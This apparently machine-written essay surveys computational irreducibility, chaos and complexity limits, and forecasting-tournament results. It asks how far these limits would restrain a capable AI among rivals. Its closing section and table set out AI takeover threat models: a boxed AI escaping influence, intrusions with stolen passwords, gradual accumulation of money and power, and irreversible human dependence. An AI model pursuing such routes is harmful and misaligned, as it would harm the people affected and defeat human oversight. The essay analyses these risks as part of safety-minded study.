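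Even if P ≠ NC, a large parallel speedup could still be possible. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* studies simple fluid models in which particles move between grid points and collide. It shows, under a further unproved assumption, that predicting t steps takes at least about √t rounds of parallel computation. That bound would allow a million steps to be predicted in about a thousand rounds, though the paper conjectures that no polynomial saving is possible.

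*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), which applies these ideas to AI, goes too far in claiming that Rule 110's universality means each step must be computed in sequence, without shortcuts. If P differs from NC, P-completeness implies a weaker limit that still matters for AI, because a company that doubles its number of chips may not finish a step-by-step computation any sooner.

### A formal definition

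Wolfram's informal definition is hard to make precise. If it means that a program must produce exactly the same rows as the automaton, the claim of irreducibility is false for a trivial reason. A program could swap every 0 and 1, run a rule altered to match, and swap the digits back at the end. It would not be a shortcut, even though it would never produce the original intermediate rows.

Zwirn and Delahaye reject several alternative definitions of computational irreducibility. One requires the shortest description of a row to get longer as the process runs, but a block of ones that grows by one cell at each end meets that condition and is easy to predict. Another uses logical depth, a measure of how long the shortest program for an object takes to run. This fails for processes with yes-or-no results, since a one-digit answer is never deep. They also reject a definition based on speed alone,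 because they want irreducibility to mean that any method must follow roughly the same path as the process.

Their final definition allows a program to reach the nth state indirectly. A process is irreducible if every program that finds its nth state, for every n, produces information about each earlier state along the way, in order. A fixed second program must be able to recover each earlier state from this information in much less time than the simulation takes per step on average. They prove that if a process is irreducible, no program can find its nth state faster than an efficient simulation by more than a constant factor.

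They leave open whether any explicit process meets the definition, and suggest Rule 30, Rule 110, the powers of two in decimal and the prime numbers as candidates. At least the last two fail. To find 2¹⁰⁰, we can start from 2 and square six times, with two extra doublings, instead of doubling 99 times. For large n, repeated squaring with fast multiplication is much quicker than listing all the powers in turn. Number theorists have known since the 1980s how to find the nth prime much faster than by listing all the earlier ones. This doesn't settle whether Rule 30 is irreducible, but failing to think of a shortcut is not enough reason to call a process irreducible.

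*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) reports the criticism that irreducibility seems to depend on how a problem is represented. The powers of two also illustrate this, since 2ⁿ in binary is a 1 followed by n zeros.

### Can a physical system be undecidable?

In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that a single particle moving in three dimensions could in principle act as a computer. The particle's position stores the computer's data, a long row of binary digits that the computer reads one at a time. The digits on one side of the reading point form a coordinate x, and those on the other side form a coordinate y. Moving the reading point by one place shifts a digit from y to x. For example, x = 0.01 and y = 0.101 become x = 0.101 and y = 0.01. Each shift stretches one direction by a factor of two and squeezes the other, much as chaotic systems do. With suitable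 forces, the particle's motion carries out the steps of any chosen program.

Whether the particle ever enters a certain region can then depend on whether the program ever stops, and no algorithm can determine that for every program. Unlike the limit from chaos, this one applies even if the observer knows the starting position exactly. But like the halting problem, it only affects questions about whether something will *ever* happen, not where the particle will be after a given number of steps.

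Moore also asked whether a fluid could compute. Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, constructed a flow of an ideal fluid, one without viscosity, that can simulate any computer. The velocity at each point never changes, and a speck performs the computation as it drifts with the fluid. Two of the researchers, quoted by CRM, a mathematics research centre in Catalonia, say the flow's unpredictability comes from mathematical logic and not from a lack of knowledge.

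All of these constructions depend on idealisations.

| System | Main idealisations |
|---|---|
| Moore's particle | unlimited precision, no noise |
| Ideal fluid in a curved space | unlimited precision, no viscosity, a specially designed geometry |
| Ideal fluid in ordinary space | unlimited precision, no viscosity, infinite energy, computations that spread without limit |
| Viscous fluid in certain curved spaces | unlimited precision, a suitable geometry |

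The third row comes from *Computability and Beltrami fields in Euclidean space* and *Computability and Undecidability for Euler Fluids*. The last row comes from a newer study described in a UPC university news article, *Fluids such as water air and volcanic lava can have unpredictable trajectories*. Fortnow's catalogue also lists a paper on universal computation in viscous flows driven by an outside force.

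Unlimited precision is probably the most important idealisation. In a box one metre wide, a coordinate fixed to within the width of an atom holds about 33 binary digits, so two coordinates hold about 66. Even precision down to the Planck length, far below anything physicists can measure, would give only about 116 digits per coordinate. A deterministic system with finitely many distinguishable states must eventually repeat itself, so an observer could in principle answer every question about its future by running it until it repeats. Noise would also overwrite the stored digits long before a complicated program finished.

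Real computers avoid the problem by storing data in many separate parts and correcting small errors. They show that matter can compute, and predicting what a computer will do is a real case of the same difficulty. No similar process is known in the atmosphere or the sea, so undecidability adds little to the limits on forecasting them.

### Where shortcuts turn up

Even Rule 30 allows small shortcuts. Eighteen neighbouring cells determine the middle six cells six steps later, so a program can replace 36 cell updates with one lookup in a table of all 262,144 possible patterns. Larger tables replace more updates per lookup, but their size grows exponentially with the number of input cells.

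HashLife, which Bill Gosper published in 1984, applies the same idea to Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid. An empty cell fills if exactly three of its eight neighbours are full, and a full cell stays full if two or three are. The contents of an 8 × 8 square determine its central 4 × 4 square two steps later, because influence travels only one cell per step. HashLife stores that result and reuses it wherever the same pattern appears. It combines small squares into larger ones, and each doubling in width doubles the number of steps it can jump.

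In a repetitive run, such as a "gun" that fires the same small moving pattern every 30 steps, HashLife can skip trillions of steps ahead in seconds. In a disordered run, few large squares of the grid recur, so the program gains little and can be slower than ordinary simulation. The Game of Life, like Rule 110, can carry out any computation, but that does not by itself make a particular run hard to shortcut.

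Another approach is to predict fewer details. In 2004 Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for coarse-grained descriptions of all 256 rules of the same type as Rule 30. They divided the row into blocks of a few cells and gave each block a single colour based on its contents. The coarse description works if a block's next colour depends only on the current colours of that block and its neighbours, because a program can then ignore the individual cells. In Rule 90, for example, if we keep only every second cell of every second row, the remaining cells still follow Rule 90.

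They found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules, including Rule 110 but not Rule 30. They concluded that complex systems can be predictable at the level people care about, even when their details are not. This is a serious objection to the stronger versions of Wolfram's claim, but the result for Rule 110 is less impressive than it sounds. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, a longer paper on the same work, explains that some sequences of cells can appear in Rule 110 only during the first few steps. If we colour a block black when it contains such a sequence and white otherwise, every block soon turns white and stays white. We can predict this correctly, but we learn almost nothing about what the system is computing. Another coarse description keeps more information but needs 63 colours. The paper notes that these results do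 not make Rule 110 decidable.

Coarse descriptions are more useful in physics. Predicting every particle in a lattice gas is P-complete, but in suitable models the average motion of many particles follows the usual equations for fluids. Engineers who want the force on a bridge need only the averages. Using averages removes the limit from irreducibility, but chaos may still limit prediction, because the averages can themselves be chaotic.

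### Wolfram's pockets of reducibility and AI

Wolfram argues that every irreducible system still has infinitely many predictable parts, which he calls pockets of reducibility. In his view, science has succeeded because scientists look for these pockets and describe them. Rule 30 has some near its edges. Along its right edge, every diagonal line of cells repeats with a period that is a power of two. But the periods grow with distance from the edge, and the 54th diagonal repeats only after 4,194,304 rows, so this pattern does not help predict the middle column.

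In a 2024 essay on whether AI can solve science, Wolfram argued that neural networks can find pockets of reducibility, including ones humans have missed, but cannot get past computational irreducibility. In his experiments, networks predicted simple behaviour reasonably well and complicated behaviour badly. In a 2023 essay on ChatGPT, he had described a trade-off in which systems that make fuller use of computation are harder to train and understand.

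The general point seems right, since an AI system is a computation and the theorems apply to it. But the experiments provide little evidence about the most capable AI systems. A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only that many steps in sequence before it answers, so it has to guess the result of a longer process. An AI agent, however, can write a simulation and run it. It can also look for a proof that a shortcut exists, which is a different task from predicting cells by pattern recognition.

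Wolfram also concludes that nobody can foresee everything a powerful AI will do. The same conclusion follows from the halting problem for programs in general, but designers can sometimes choose a program whose important properties they can prove.

### How much does irreducibility add to hardness and chaos?

Critics of *A New Kind of Science* argued that much of what it presented as new was already known in computer science. In a 2002 review, Scott Aaronson used standard techniques to answer some of the book's questions about complexity. The criticism has merit because the firmest results about irreducibility come from universality, the time hierarchy theorem and P-completeness. Computer scientists had the first two by 1965 and the third by the 1970s.

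Wolfram's claim of irreducibility is somewhat different from a claim of NP-hardness. NP-hardness concerns an infinite family of inputs, while irreducibility can concern one run from one starting state. The question of irreducibility also arises for processes that complexity theory counts as easy, such as Rule 30, where simulating n rows takes only polynomial time. Nobody has proved that any natural process is irreducible.

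The practical effect of irreducibility is clearest when the steps of a calculation have to be done in sequence. In 1999 Ron Rivest of MIT published a puzzle that required about 80 trillion squarings in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a certain large number. He expected it to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after three and a half years on one ordinary processor, and a team using specialised chips then solved it in about two months. Nobody found a mathematical shortcut, but Rivest had one from the start, because anyone who knows the two prime factors of the large number can compute the answer quickly. Whether a process is effectively irreducible can therefore depend on what the reasoner knows about it.

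Extending the idea to societies and economies is more speculative. Nobody has written down a fixed rule that an economy follows, so nobody can prove that there is no shortcut to predicting it. Coarse-graining is a further difficulty for the claim, because some totals can be predicted without simulating individuals. A large insurer can predict roughly how many customers will die within the year, because random variations in independent deaths largely cancel. Bank runs and wars are much harder to average out, because people react to each other.

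Societies do contain computers, though, and people can base decisions on their output. If two firms agree to settle a dispute by the value of the trillionth cell in Rule 30's middle column, nobody knows how to predict the winner without a huge calculation. Most decisions don't depend on such calculations, and a rival who wants to predict a firm's prices can usually learn more from its costs and past behaviour than from simulating everyone who works there.

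## How much would these limits restrain a more capable reasoner among rivals?

Nobody plays chess perfectly, but the best programs still beat every human. One reasoner can be far ahead of the rest even when the same limit applies to all of them. Amodei's and Heninger's statements about chaos are about what no reasoner can do. In a rivalry between companies, countries or AI systems, relative advantage matters more, and theorems about hardness and chaos do not determine how large that advantage can get.

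### Gwern's reply, premise by premise

Gwern breaks the complexity argument into premises and asks whether each is true. The table lists the main premises with Gwern's replies, and adds the kind of support each reply has.

| Premise | Gwern's reply | Support for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse | Few people need exact answers to the worst instances, and planners can often change the problem | Theory for some problems, experience for many others |
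| The best reasoner can solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals | Faster programs and more hardware can make a large difference | Theory allows this, but the size of the difference is empirical |
| Slightly larger instances bring only slightly larger rewards | In a contest, a small edge can decide who wins | Arithmetic, if the contest has many rounds |
| Slightly larger rewards have small effects in the long run | Small gains compound | Arithmetic, if the edge lasts |
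| AI matters only if it does better on hard tasks | Many copies of an ordinary worker would change a great deal | Empirical |

As an example of a good approximate answer, Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length by 2007. Theory guarantees approximations this good only for some problems, such as knapsack. For other problems, the reply that approximate answers can be good enough relies on how well solvers have done in practice.

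Good approximations also help the less capable side. A shipping company with a perfect route planner would travel at most 0.0474% less on that tour than a rival using the 2007 route. A more capable reasoner gains most from problems that it can solve and its rivals can't, rather than from those that all of them or none of them can solve.

Changing the problem can work even when no good approximation exists. A warehouse robot may navigate less well than a human worker, so engineers paint lines or put barcode tags on the floor to guide it. No theorem predicts when such a change will be available.

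Complexity theory ignores constant factors, so two reasoners can face the same exponential growth and still differ greatly in speed. If one runs the same algorithm a thousand times as fast, it finishes in a day what takes the other almost three years. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without fast algorithms for NP-hard problems if their imperfect methods were better than people's.

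Extra hardware helps little where brute force is the only method, since a millionfold increase in computing power adds only about 20 variables to the problems a machine can solve. It helps much more where the running time is polynomial. If designing a mind gets harder as the square of its intelligence, as Naam supposed, the same increase would allow a mind a thousand times as intelligent, though it is unclear what that would mean. Gwern points out that a machine could copy itself, so its successor need never be less able than it is.

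Repeated rounds can magnify a small edge. A player with a 55% chance of winning each round wins 59% of best-of-five contests, 84% of best-of-101 contests and 99.9% of best-of-1,001 contests. The best chess program of 2016 had a much larger edge over Magnus Carlsen at his peak. By the standard rating formula, it would have scored about 94% against him in single games and, if we ignore draws, won about 99.8% of five-game matches.

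This arithmetic assumes that the rounds are independent and equally important. A rivalry settled by a single war or election has few rounds, and in a long rivalry the weaker side can copy what works. Copying can also limit compounding. An investor who earns 1% a year more than a rival ends up 64% richer after 50 years, but only if the rival never learns the method.

Gwern's point about copies holds even if AI cannot solve harder problems. It takes more than 15 years to train a champion Go player, but anyone with a program of that strength can copy it to another computer. The 10,000 AI agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours put in up to 880,000 hours in total, or 440 years of full-time work for one person.

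Gwern says that any one of these objections destroys the argument from complexity. That seems right, because the argument needs all its premises, but its conclusion could still be true for another reason.

### Do longer horizons shrink the advantage?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns as the planning horizon gets longer. Forecast errors grow with the horizon until even a sophisticated forecast is no more accurate than a simple rule of thumb, such as expecting average weather for the season. They regard companies and countries as chaotic in a loose sense, because so many hard-to-predict people interact in them.

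They conclude that AI would be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. A client can check a bridge design before construction starts, but nobody can assess a ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing with an all-AI firm, and doubt that the all-AI firm would have much of an advantage. So they think an AI with long-term goals should be compared with people who have AI tools, rather than with people as they are today.

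As evidence, they cite the army test scores of Swedish men. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. This is weak evidence about AI because the scores show which men became executives, not how much better a company would do under a more able executive, and they cover only the range of human ability.

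More importantly, pursuing a long-term goal doesn't require a long-term forecast. A planner can take a step, see what happens and plan again, just as feedback can keep a chaotic system on course. An AI that was slightly better than its rivals at each step could build a large lead over several years without predicting more than a few weeks ahead.

Their comparison also assumes that people using AI tools will keep doing better than the tools alone. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, points out that in chess the human partner became useless around 2013. But running a company, unlike chess, has no fixed rules or clear winner, so human judgement may stay useful there for longer.

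In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to outperform people by a wide margin only in the few tasks where human limitations such as slowness matter a lot. In many other tasks, they think trained people are already close to the limit and most of the remaining error is irreducible because it comes from chance in the events themselves. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

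### Results from forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments can test the first of these predictions. Since 2024, the forecasting website Metaculus has compared professional forecasters with bots that typically search the news and use language models to estimate probabilities. In spring 2026, 173 bots entered, and ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, and combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast.

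For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did, for example 49% instead of 60%. The table shows the averages from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Statistically clear lead for the professionals? |
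|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| May–August 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The latest result is a statistical tie, but it doesn't show that the teams were equally good. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either team could really have been several points better. Professionals still took the top four individual places, ahead of every bot. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals had beaten every bot.

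Adding more bots made the team worse. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, so many copies of a forecaster help only if the forecaster is good.

AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and programs. AI systems took the top two places in the summer 2026 Cup, and no AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In the spring Cup, the best AI had come third. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says that a year earlier he had thought language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and that he now thinks they are close. (He works with the company behind the AI that came third.)

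A high rank in the Cup partly reflects how many questions a participant answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup, and also 37th among the 51 participants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. So it finished ahead of 500 participants who answered fewer questions, but only 14 within that group. Answering more questions is a real advantage over rivals, but it is different from having better foresight.

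So far, Narayanan and Kapoor have been right about forecasting, because AI has matched a team of professionals without clearly beating it. But the bots closed a gap of 20 points in less than a year, so the prediction could fail soon. The tournaments barely test Barak and Edelman's claim about long horizons, because the tournament questions are about events only weeks or months away.

### A shared ceiling or a crossing point?

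Parity between people and AI might mean that both have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, or that AI has caught up with people and is still improving. Scores alone cannot show which. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, a raw success rate depends on how hard the questions are, so a tournament can only rank forecasters against each other.

Daniel Reeves argues that forecasters share a ceiling on accuracy. In a 2010 study, he and his colleagues found that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, had errors only 3% smaller than those of a simple statistical model for American football and 6% smaller for film revenues. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep games uncertain. On Metaculus, the professionals' improvement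 over a naive guess was about three times as large as the markets' improvement in the sports data. The essay puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70%.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides some evidence for each view. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute warns that the comparison is less reliable because the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, says in *Not So Fast* that language models have not matched its forecasters in its work for clients, though it calls this a small sample.

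Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters in the main comparison could see the market price from ten days before their forecasts were due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 527 sets of forecasts, nearly all by AI. On the market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none demonstrably did better. We would expect this if market prices were close to the limit of what can be predicted, but also if most AI systems made a good price worse. The two that came closest to beating the market were an AI system and the superforecasters' median forecast, so the market price may not be the limit.

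The Metaculus results also suggest that at least one of the two teams had not learned everything it could from public information, even though their average scores were close. If both had, they would have given nearly the same probabilities. But the margin of error in the spring tournament implies that their scores typically differed by about 18 points on a single question, which means that one team gave the outcome about 1.2 times as much probability as the other.

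How much a more capable reasoner could improve on current forecasts is a matter of guesswork. Astral Codex Ten estimates, by analogy with earlier advances in forecasting and chess, that if a market gave a 50% chance to an event that later happened, the best possible AI would on average have given it between 54% and 62%.

Even a four-percentage-point edge could be worth a lot if an AI could use it repeatedly. Suppose an AI correctly estimates a 54% chance for events priced at 50%, and bets 8% of its current money on each one in turn. Over 1,000 independent bets, its money would typically grow about 25-fold if its bets did not move the price and nobody copied them.

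### Some ceilings come from the data

In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in 2020, many able forecasters did little better than a simple method. The 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for families with a 15-year-old child, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had thousands of facts about each of some 4,000 families, which researchers had gathered between the child's birth and age nine. The best models explained only about a fifth of the variation in grades and material hardship and about a twentieth for the other outcomes, which was barely better than a simple model with four variables.

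Later work suggests part of this ceiling came from the data. Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and, in a 2024 paper, traced some of the errors to circumstances the survey had not measured and others to the difficulty of learning patterns from the small number of families surveyed. Separately, Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a neural network on detailed records of millions of Danes. It beat standard life tables and other models at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years.

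The Danish study predicted a different outcome, so it doesn't show that better records would have made the Fragile Families predictions accurate. But an error that is irreducible with one set of data can be reduced with another. A cleverer analyst with the same survey might improve the predictions very little, while a rival with medical or financial records might improve them a lot.

### Measuring a hundred times as finely

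A toy example shows how much an advantage in data is worth in a chaotic system. Suppose two traders forecast the price of grain in a distant port. Their forecast errors double every day, and a forecast is useful while its error is below 10%. The first trader knows the current state of the market to within 1%, and the second to within 0.01%.

The horizon formula gives the first trader a forecast horizon of log₂(10/1) ≈ 3.3 days and the second log₂(10/0.01) ≈ 10 days. The difference, log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 days, would be the same for any other tolerance.

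The extra 6.6 days are decisive if a ship takes a week to reach the port. The second trader's error seven days ahead is only about 1.3%, while the first trader's forecast becomes useless in under four days. The extra days make no difference on a two-day voyage, where both traders can forecast the price on arrival, or on a month-long one, where neither can.

The table shows what happens if both traders improve their measurements and the second stays a hundred times as precise.

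| Measurement errors | First trader's horizon | Second trader's horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.01% | 3.3 days | 10.0 days | 3.0 |
| 0.01% and 0.0001% | 10.0 days | 16.6 days | 1.7 |
| 0.0001% and 0.000001% | 16.6 days | 23.3 days | 1.4 |

The lead stays at 6.6 days but shrinks relative to the horizon, which fits Barak and Edelman's claim about diminishing returns. Neither trader can ever predict a month ahead, but the second can still profit from every week-long voyage, so a limit on prediction does not cap the gains from using a short lead repeatedly.

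The first trader could catch up by buying the same data, or make up for worse forecasts by acting faster. A trader whose ship arrives in three days needs only a three-day forecast. Speed can replace some foresight, which matters for AI because software can often react much faster than a human organisation. If errors doubled every second instead of every day, the lead would be 6.6 seconds, which is too short for a committee to use but long enough for a program that trades in milliseconds.

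### Which risks depend on foresight?

Scenarios in which AI does serious harm differ in how much exact prediction or optimisation they need. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the evidence so far.

| Scenario | What the AI needs | How much the limits restrain it |
|---|---|---|
| A boxed AI sets off a long chain of events with a single remark | An exact forecast of many human reactions, with no chance to correct errors | Almost completely |
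| An AI reads well-encrypted messages by computation alone | Solutions to instances that designers made hard | Probably a great deal, if the hardness assumptions hold |
| An AI works out in advance the best strategy for the next 30 years | Long forecasts and exact optimisation | A great deal, though it may still find a better strategy than its rivals |
| An AI breaks into many computers through faulty software and stolen passwords | Ordinary skill and many attempts | Little |
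| An AI gains money and influence over several years, revising its plans as it goes | A small edge in many short steps | Little |
| Companies and armies hand over so much work to AI that people can no longer take it back | Competence, low cost and large numbers | Little |

The first three scenarios need abilities that chaos and hardness restrict. The others need no forecast beyond the usual horizon and no exact solution to an NP-hard problem. An attacker with a 1% chance of breaking into any one computer has a 95% chance of getting into at least one of 300, if the attempts are independent. The attempts may not be independent in practice, because one failed attack can alert the other targets.

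Even if all forecasters faced the same limit on accuracy, an AI could still gain an advantage by making more forecasts. Most organisations make important decisions without consulting a professional forecaster. An AI only as accurate as the ten professionals on Metaculus, but able to produce a forecast for every decision within minutes, would have better forecasts than most of its rivals.

Rivals can use AI too, and in the last three scenarios they would probably restrain a capable AI more than chaos or hardness would. For example, Barak and Edelman suggest that people with AI tools could prove that far more software is free of certain faults, which would make break-ins harder. How well rivals can restrain the leading AI depends on how far ahead it is and how quickly others notice what it is doing, and we can't predict either from complexity theory or chaos theory.
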